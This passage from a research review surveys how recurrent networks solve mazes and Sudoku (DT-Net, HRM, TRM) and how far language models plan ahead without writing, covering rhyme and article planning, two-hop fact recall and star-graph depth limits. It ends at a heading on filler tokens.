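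The training mazes always started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several open neighbors, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, and extra iterations didn't help. The training mazes also had no loops. When the researchers added loops by opening walls at random, the accuracy of both networks fell quickly, and DT-Net's output stopped changing after 30 iterations.

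On mazes with loops, DT-Net made the same mistakes as dead-end filling. Its output matched a dead-end-filling program's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, including mazes the program gets wrong. Agreement on errors is much stronger evidence of a similar method than agreement on correct answers, which any good maze solver would show. The match is incomplete because DT-Net has trouble when the start is in the middle of a corridor, unlike dead-end filling.

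In the training mazes, filling the dead ends leaves only the shortest route, so training could not favor one rule over the other. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The term fits only loosely, because dead-end filling doesn't represent a goal that could be wrong, but is a heuristic that stops working when a maze has more than one route.

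Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. Opening each wall with a probability of only 1% sharply raised overall accuracy, but the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer resembled any rule the researchers could identify. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) tried a more stable version of these networks. Training on 9 × 9 mazes often produced trivial solutions that did not extrapolate, so the experiments used 17 × 17 mazes for training and 33 × 33 mazes for testing.

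Whether a network settled into a stable state was a poor indicator of whether its answer was correct. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did on all 100 mazes of 39 × 39 squares, yet its answers were correct. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point but made errors on large mazes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that later recurrent models also oscillate near their solutions.

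### Sudoku by passing messages

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Each cell therefore constrains 20 others. If a cell contains a 7, a solver can cross out 7 in those 20 cells, which may leave one of them with a single option. The solver can then fill in that cell and repeat the process from there.

Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, built a network around this structure. It keeps a vector $h_j$ for each cell *j*, and at every step *t* each cell receives messages from the set $N(j)$ of cells that constrain it:

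$$m_j^t = \sum_{i \in N(j)} f(h_i^{t-1}, h_j^{t-1}), \qquad h_j^t = g(h_j^{t-1}, x_j, m_j^t).$$

Here $x_j$ encodes the cell's position and its digit, if the puzzle supplies one. The functions *f* and *g* are small learned networks, the same for every cell and step. The network was trained to predict the correct digit in every cell at each of 32 steps.

The Sudoku puzzles had 17 to 34 digits filled in. The network solved 94.1% of the hardest ones, with 17 digits, after 32 steps, and 96.6% after 64 steps. Even puzzles with 33 digits took about ten steps. A version that passed messages only once solved none. In one example, the first step ruled out the given digits as candidates for the other cells in their row, as a person would.

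Crossing out options doesn't solve every Sudoku, so hand-coded solvers also search. They try a digit in a cell, follow the consequences and remove the digit if they reach a contradiction. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the network does something similar or has only learned more elaborate patterns of elimination.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its successors

Interest in such networks grew in June 2025, when Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. In each round, HRM updates a fast state several times and then a slow state once. A few rounds make up a segment. The model can output an answer after each segment and runs for up to 16 segments.

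*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM, trained on variations of 1,000 puzzles, solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles on which three language models from early 2025 scored zero. HRM's creators also claimed 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested that claim on hidden tasks. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its split into a fast and a slow state made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size, and most of the benefit came from the outer loop, which repeatedly refines the answer.

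Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much the same on Sudoku. A transformer that applied the same eight layers 16 times did slightly better than HRM, while networks that didn't repeat layers had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong at the end.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with one small network that alternately updates a working state and an answer. TRM raised the score on Sudoku-Extreme to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that repetition helps so much more than a larger network would because it reduces overfitting, but leaves the question open. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) merges TRM's two states into one and gains another 3.8 points.

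Repetition matters less on other tasks. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's route through a maze changes little after the first update of the slow state. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reaches most of its accuracy on that benchmark at the first step. TRM also receives an identifier for each puzzle, and its accuracy drops to zero if the identifier is blank or random. This suggests that TRM relies heavily on what it stored about each puzzle in training, which leaves little for the iterations to work out.

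### Refinement or guessing

Ren and Liu found that on individual puzzles, HRM rarely approaches a solution gradually. The error falls quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many segments, and then either drops to zero almost at once or never reaches it. Sometimes the state settles at a fixed point that belongs to a wrong answer. In one puzzle they mapped two fixed points, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the model moved toward whichever was closer to where it started.

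They compared these wrong answers with a simple count of rule violations,

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(\mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1,\ 0),$$

which adds up the surplus copies of each digit *d* in each row, column and box *u* of the proposed grid $\hat y$. Only a correct grid scores 0. In the mapped puzzle, the wrong fixed point lay in a shallow dip, so the model would have had to pass through grids with more violations to reach the right answer. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimizes this count.

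HRM can fail even on a Sudoku with one empty cell. On nearly finished puzzles, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Its training assumes that a solved puzzle is a fixed point, but this was not true for easy puzzles, which were missing from the training set. Adding easy puzzles removed these failures and raised the score on hard puzzles to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses. Rodrigues and Kang instead describe "constraint-aware iterative refinement", partly because the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 steps. But a steadily falling average is consistent with both accounts. If ten puzzles each have 30 wrong cells and the model solves one of them completely at each step, the average falls by 3 per step, although no puzzle improves gradually. Ren and Liu found this kind of smooth average in their own data. Rodrigues and Kang's interventions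 do show that the slow state carries information specific to the puzzle, because replacing it with the state from another Sudoku moved the output toward that puzzle's digits.

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. They used 1,000 puzzles from a list of especially hard ones, so the scores aren't comparable with TRM's 87.4%.

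| Version | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| with attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |

In the version with attention, the puzzles solved late took a median of 62 steps. The state changed by a roughly constant amount per step, then jumped at the step that solved the puzzle. For 99.3% of these puzzles, that step changed the slow state more than any earlier step had. The state then settled, and the model never lost its solutions to 859 of the 875 solved puzzles. It lost its solutions to the other 16 but recovered them by step 512.

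On the 125 puzzles that remained unsolved, the model's state kept changing throughout. Ren and Liu's account of a model stuck at a wrong fixed point therefore doesn't describe most failures here, though the two studies examined different models. The jumps support Ren and Liu, but arbitrary guessing would almost never solve a hard Sudoku, which has dozens of empty cells, so the updates must somehow keep the guesses close to grids that obey the rules.

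### When repeated updates amount to search

Whether a process is a search depends on whether it keeps several candidates, whether something evaluates them, and whether it can give one up for another. Repetition can't be the criterion, because all these systems apply one rule many times. The presence or absence of a fixed point can't be either. Value iteration settles at a fixed point and compares every available step on the way, while DT-Net usually alternates between two states and compares nothing.

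| Process | Alternatives present | What decides between them | Can a rejected option return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end filling | no | nothing | no |
| Value iteration | the steps from each square | estimated reward | yes, if its value rises |
| Crossing out Sudoku digits | the digits left in each cell | conflict with a known digit | no |
| Sokoban network | several paths | strength of activity | yes |
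| HRM and TRM on Sudoku | apparently one grid at a time | not known | apparently |

By these criteria, value iteration is a search with lookahead, even though each square compares only its own neighbors. Dead-end filling is pure relaxation because each round removes what has become inconsistent until nothing is left to remove. Crossing out digits falls between the two. It keeps a list of options for each cell but never ranks them or tries one out, so it stalls when two digits both remain possible.

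A model that cannot change a digit once it has filled it in can fail a Sudoku by committing too early. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares models that fill in the empty cells over several steps. In 45.6% of 287 puzzles that its new model solved and a standard one did not, the standard model had committed too early to a cell that required search. The new model left such cells until fewer options remained.

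HRM and TRM on Sudoku are the hardest to classify. They may be using trial and error, with the state moving from grid to grid and staying only where the rules are satisfied. That would be a search with one candidate at a time if the network leaves a grid because it is wrong. The settling that Krishna and colleagues observed fits this. Rodrigues and Kang could read rule violations from HRM's state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions their probes used did no more damage than removing random ones. The state therefore contains information about violations, but no experiment has shown that the model acts on it. One test would be to edit the state so that a wrong grid appears free of violations and see whether the model stays with it.

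Running these models several times produces a clearer form of search. Exchanging the digits of a Sudoku consistently, say every 1 for a 4 and every 4 for a 1, leaves the puzzle equivalent, but HRM treats it as a new input. Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine such variants and took a majority vote among the runs that finished, which raised its score from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and voting among ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. According to *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026), this can work because changing the form of the input can remove the wrong fixed point. The network produces candidate answers by relaxation, and a few lines of ordinary code compare them and choose one.

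## How far ahead language models prepare their words

The recurrent Sudoku models can change a digit after filling it in, but a language model can't take back a token. Each token also limits what can sensibly follow. For example, "accountant" no longer fits after "Someone who handles financial records is a". To choose the right article, a model needs information about the noun before it writes the article.

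Claims that language models prepare words in advance differ in strength. The weakest is that researchers can read a future word from the model's internal state. A stronger claim is that something in that state causes the model to write the word later. The strongest is that it also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the future word. Lookahead requires this last effect, because without it a possible future doesn't affect the present choice.

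Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning, meaning planning that a model doesn't write out, by two conditions:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept *t* that causes it to write *t* at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words before *t* that make *t* fit.

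Two of the paper's examples show what each condition excludes. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output far ahead even though the model isn't planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This meets the forward condition but probably not the backward one, since the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

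### What probes can read

Early work tested only whether future words can be read from a model's internal states. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from a single internal state. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), the probes could predict four tokens ahead, but only from some layers.

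In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished computation that a model does to help predict later tokens from computation that it needs now and reuses later. An example of reuse is recognizing Texas as a state, which may help a model predict the next word and, later, the capital. Nainani and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found little information about future tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

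In ordinary text, probes can't predict a model's tokens far in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue random passages, then trained probes to predict the token a given number of positions ahead. Accuracy fell with each additional position, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer, where planning should be useful. For 12 kinds of task, they trained small adapters to predict each of the next eight tokens from a model's activations. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the adapter's five best guesses. In a model with 7 billion weights that they had trained on the same tasks, accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens, the first of which is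 the one the model is about to write. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3, a general-purpose model with 32 billion weights. The adapters could predict tokens further ahead only on tasks where the written reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

A low score is weak evidence against planning, since a model can plan what a sentence will say without choosing its exact words. But the researchers also tried to read the final answer in a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probability the adapter assigned to the right answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. The model seems to work out this answer as it writes.

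A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is 0 if *A* and *B* are independent and grows the more one reveals about the other. Here *A* summarizes the model's activations on the text so far, and *B* summarizes its final activation just before it writes a particular later token. Raw activations have too many dimensions for this calculation, so the researchers trained another network to sort them into a limited number of codes. They then counted how often the codes occurred together.

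Small models built like the smallest GPT-3 were trained on two artificial tasks. On strings from an artificial grammar, their activations held about a fifth as much information about the tenth token after the next one as about the next one. On path-finding problems, the information did not decline with distance in this way. In the easier version, the activations held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network does.

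Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, its earlier activations held more information about the other correct route than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model therefore seems to distinguish between routes it does not take, as a search would, though the measurement doesn't show whether it compares them. The researchers scaled the mutual information within each experiment, so readers can compare how quickly information fades in the two tasks, but not how much information there is in each.

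The distance can also change while a model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models with 7 to 8 billion weights to guess people's heights, 60 in a row. Regressions on the activations predicted near guesses much better than distant ones. For the third guess ahead, eight tokens away, the share of variance explained rose during the sequence to nearly 0.8 in one model and almost 1 in the other. The researchers infer that models plan more firmly once the context consists mostly of their own text. But they also made the models always choose the most probable token, which can lead to repetitive output. If the guesses had settled into a pattern, later ones would be predictable from earlier ones without any planning. The study includes no intervention that could rule this out.

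### The noun before the article

Hanna and Ameisen tested their two conditions on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The models completed descriptions like the one about financial records. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models always did. The middle two sometimes wrote "an" where it belonged, and only the largest did so in more than 80% of those cases.

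The smaller models often got the noun or number right but failed to make the word before it agree. In a second task, a model is told that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and has to write "is" before "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers used transcoders to examine the models' internal computations. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of an MLP using a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, which makes it easier to interpret than the MLP's own activations. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an".

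The researchers then intervened on these planning features. They set the features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing them made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights that often got it wrong. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. For nouns that take "a", neither intervention made much difference.

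A feature for accounting might raise the score of "an" directly. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. The noun therefore influences the article largely through intermediate features, as the backward condition requires. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the same kind of planning occurs. Their version of the task with Spanish articles worked less well.

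The models choose between *a* and *an* by combining a heuristic with a little lookahead. They write *a* by default, which is usually right, and information about the coming noun overrides the default when *an* is needed. The plan extends only one word past the article. The mechanism also seems specific to this choice, because the same models use different features for rhymes and often don't adapt the words that precede the rhyme.

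### A rhyme before the line

A rhyming couplet tests planning over a longer span because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that may be ten tokens back. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison as well as the word "rabbit". When they injected features for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of these experiments outside the original paper.

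This is the clearest case of both conditions holding over most of a line. It also shows two candidate endings present at once, but not how the model chooses between them. The evidence is a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines that a larger Qwen model had written on 43 topics. The largest of the five models completed the couplet with an exact rhyme in about 60% of cases. They traced which features led to the rhyming word in up to 100 couplets per model. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. As the line nears its end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Rhyme features there, such as one for words that sound like "stayed", activate similar features in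 the second line, which then make a rhyming word more likely.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written with and without this intervention, then pushed the model toward the new rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The intervention had changed words in the middle of the second line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

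The largest model sometimes planned over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers added such features to unrelated children's stories, larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word. Few outputs contained the word, adapted to it and also stayed coherent, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers steered.

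Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them earlier left the preceding words unchanged. The same prompt can therefore lead one model to plan its rhyme and another to choose it late.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal because they found it in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion weights and found only one, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, that carried a rhyme forward to the line break and used it from there. The results differ mostly because the two studies count different things as planning.

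To steer models from one rhyme sound to another, Maar and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of 105 first lines for each of ten sounds. For each pair of sounds, they took the difference between the averages and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token while the model wrote the second line. Most models then reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

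Changing the activations at the last word of the first line, which the second line must rhyme with, changes the model's record of its input. This would switch the rhyme even in a model that looks the word up only at the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that point before writing the second line.

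Ma and Rui compared the two positions by activation patching. They copied activations in all layers at once from a couplet with a different rhyme and recorded how often the model switched to that rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 continuations from five pairs of prompts.

| Model (billions of weights) | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14) | 63% | 7% |
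| Qwen3 (32) | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 75% | 2% |

Probes can predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, which is another case of probes finding information that a model doesn't use. In the large Gemma model, however, the rhyme depends on the last word until around layer 30 and on the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. They tested only five prompt pairs, but Maar and colleagues' method gives the same result for this model.

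The two studies also test for backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still find the rhyme there whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, gave the model only its own second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had it choose the last word again. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This test can detect a weak effect that the first line would mask in Hanna and Ameisen's setup.

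An above-chance effect could arise without a plan for the rhyme. Lines that end in "rain" and "pain" share topics as well as a sound, and an average over such lines probably captures some of both. A second line about bad weather would make "rain" likely even if the model had not prepared a rhyme. Maar and colleagues' evidence on articles is harder to explain by shared topics. In all 23 models they tested, including small ones, steering at the question mark toward an answer like "heart" instead of "eye" made the model use "a" more often and "an" less often. Hanna and Ameisen's small models had the same bias toward "a", so strong steering can expose a connection too weak to determine the article in ordinary use.

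The studies agree on timing more than their titles suggest. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the output only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four couplets, steering replaced the last two to five words, and patching these heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering effect. Together with the "in the night" phrases in Qwen-3, this suggests that open models of this size usually look ahead over a phrase and seldom over a whole line.

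### Plans in code

Code is more tightly constrained than verse, since a wrong early token can make a program fail. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights solves correctly. They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later token from the output. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. They assigned no clear label to the other 36.

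In one task, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it does by adding an instruction that contains the index 1. A feature for "1" is already active before the model writes the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. The comma makes sense only because of what follows it, so this is a small but clear case of backward planning.

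Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it prepared two incompatible formulas at once and followed the wrong one. Suppressing a feature for the wrong formula led it to the right one. This failure resembles a search that finds the correct candidate but ranks a wrong one higher. The comparison somewhat favors the tuned model, since the researchers selected only tasks that it solves.

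### Training and model size

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to prepare its words. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and it receives the correct token as its next input even when its prediction was wrong. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" therefore still receives "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure, because a wrong article then stays in the text. Instruction-tuned models did better in both other studies, which is consistent with an effect of later training, but neither study isolates reinforcement learning.

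Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained some of their models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On the longer paths, accuracy rose from 60% to 85%, and the model's information about later steps became slightly more even. On the shorter paths, accuracy was slightly lower, and on the artificial grammar the horizon barely changed.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns larger models. In these studies, researchers have intervened on open models with up to 70 billion weights, but they have tested whether a plan shapes the preceding words only up to 14 billion in Hanna and Ameisen's study and 32 billion in Maar and colleagues'. The only commercial model they have intervened on is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and none of the studies covers the much larger models that companies released later. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increase with size within Qwen-3, and that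 forward planning develops first. But the 70-billion Llama model does not use the rhyme information at the line break, while the 27-billion Gemma model does, so results from one family are a poor guide to larger models in another.

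## How many dependent steps a language model can take before it writes

A model that prepares a rhyme only has to keep one word ready while it writes others. Looking several actions ahead is harder because each step depends on the result of the one before. How far a language model can look ahead without writing therefore depends on how many dependent steps it can finish in one forward pass. Adding ten numbers takes only four, because the model can add pairs at the same time and then add the results in the same way. Following ten clues, each of which gives the location of the next, takes ten dependent steps.

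### Two lookups in the right order

To answer a two-hop question such as "Who was married to the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to find John Lennon first and Yoko Ono second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the order of the layers matters because transformers seem to store a fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighboring layers. If the performer is stored in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the second lookup can use the result of the first. If the locations are reversed, the model finds Lennon in layer 20, too late to look up his marriage in layer 10.

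If a model stores each fact in one random layer, two facts are in the right order half the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. With two copies of each fact, the chance for two facts rises to five in six, because the order is then wrong only if both copies of the fact needed second come before both copies of the fact needed first.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this account. They found the first result in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. Copying an activation from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers. In those cases the model had stored both facts but had apparently run out of layers.

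### Which facts models can connect

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking two steps. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might find 1984 and then the United States, or it might answer "United States" because that name often appears near hers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a benchmark, SOCRATES, that leaves out this question because Johansson was also born in the United States.

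One study measured how often a model that knew two facts separately could combine them without writing the intermediate result. It used only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, and it excluded questions that a model could answer with the person's name removed.

| What links the two facts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
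| a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| all questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A year links the facts in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and a country links them in only 166. The overall score is therefore close to the score for years, and the high score for countries comes from a small sample. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set without the safeguards against shortcuts.

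The number of layers can't by itself explain the gap between countries and years, because both kinds of question take two lookups. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. In a model with 7 billion weights, they could also recover the linking country from the internal states more often than the linking year. This suggests that many questions about years go wrong at the first lookup.

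Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243, all four models could recall each fact and combine the two in writing, but they did no better than chance when they answered without writing out the steps first.

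The researchers then tested the layer explanation directly by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into later ones, so that every pair was in the right order. The model still performed close to chance, although this procedure also weakened its recall of the single facts. If layer order were the only obstacle, the original models should have answered at least half of the questions correctly.

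The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when they had learned one of them in ordinary training. For example, a model taught only that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the language's creator. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related asymmetry, in which models fail when the second lookup lies outside what they practiced in training. A model may learn to find Hay's birthplace from the word "Hay" in its input without learning to find it from a representation of Hay that forms halfway through its layers. The paper proposes looped layers as a remedy because they apply the same weights to both lookups.

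Yang and colleagues didn't test three-hop questions because they expected models to answer almost none correctly. Greenblatt reported in 2026 that recent models can answer some three-hop questions without first writing out the steps. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of Greenblatt's three-hop questions correctly, and 34% when the prompt added 300 counting tokens before the answer.

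### Finding a branch in a star graph

Facts are an imprecise way to count steps, because a model may have stored the combination. Xu and colleagues, in *The Depth Ceiling*, use a task in which memory doesn't help. A star graph has a center from which several branches of equal length extend, for example:

- 5, 2, 9, 4
- 5, 7, 1, 8
- 5, 3, 6, 0

The model receives the edges in random order, the center (5) and a goal at the end of one branch, say 8. It has to name the first node on the path from 5 to 8, which is 7. All the branches look the same near the center, so a rule of thumb about the neighbors can't help. The easiest method is to work backward, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 7.

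Xu and colleagues call this a depth of three, because they count the last step from 7 to the center. A model that always sees branches of this length can stop one lookup earlier, so a depth of *m* needs about *m* − 1 lookups. They leave out a depth of two, where the answer is simply the goal's neighbor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) and reported that transformers failed at it completely. They attributed the failure to the "Clever Hans cheat", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. When a network is trained to write a whole path, it is given each correct node before it predicts the next. It can then predict every node but the first by following an edge from the previous one, so it never learns the planning that the first node requires. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier paper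 didn't examine short branches. Their own version of the task requires only the first node, which removes the easy part of the answer.

Each model in their study trained on graphs of a single depth and got feedback only on whether its final answer was right, so training had very little partial progress to reward. Suppose a model can trace two edges back from the goal but needs to trace four. It reaches the middle of the right branch but still has to guess among the center's neighbors, so it scores no better than a model that traced nothing. Training on short and long branches together would reward the partial skill on the short ones. Saparov and colleagues' small networks learned to search 15 or more steps ahead almost perfectly this way.

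To compare graphs with different numbers of branches *k*, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. They credit a model with a depth if its skill is clearly above 0 for at least one number of branches.

| Model | Training examples per graph type | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
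| small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

OpenAI doesn't offer this kind of training for GPT-5.4, so the model got three solved examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. It reached a depth of seven with the examples and five without them. Its average skill was 0.82 at a depth of five and 0.63 at six, so it was making many mistakes before it reached its limit.

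The small transformer failed with ten branches even at a depth of three, while the larger language models had no trouble with this case. But a model that works backward from the goal never has to compare the branches, so this difference is not evidence that the language models search more widely.

### Learning a strategy and carrying it out

Models could take more steps when tested than they could learn from direct training. Those trained on depths of six, seven or eight did no better than guessing, but those trained on a depth of five beat chance on deeper graphs. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the maximum, but they also write that GPT-4o went four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.

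The mistakes on deeper graphs suggest that the models followed the right method but stopped too early. The models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one, like answering 1 instead of 7 in the example. Such answers made up 95% of errors for the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. In the small transformer, attention also moved from the goal toward the center over successive layers.

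The small transformer, which had eight layers, failed to learn at a depth of four, and so did versions with 16 and 32 layers. Eight layers would be enough for that depth in a network that climbs one edge per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues' does. The number of layers therefore sets an upper limit that these models never reached, because training stopped producing longer strategies first.

Two further experiments support this. When Xu and colleagues taught the language models to write the path back from the goal, the models needed only about 20 training updates to solve graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tested. They also taught the small transformer to write the path and then removed the written steps from its training one at a time. It learned to handle a depth of six without writing when there were two branches, but with three or more it failed at depths of four and above.

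The exact ceiling is uncertain. GPT-4o trained on only 100 examples per graph type, and each setting had 100 test questions. Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights learned a depth of five with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. That pattern is odd for a hard limit on depth and suggests that luck in training plays a part. Xu and colleagues think more data probably wouldn't change the result much, because performance drops so abruptly from one depth to the next. The task also lacks, by design, the hints that real problems offer.

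### What filler tokens add

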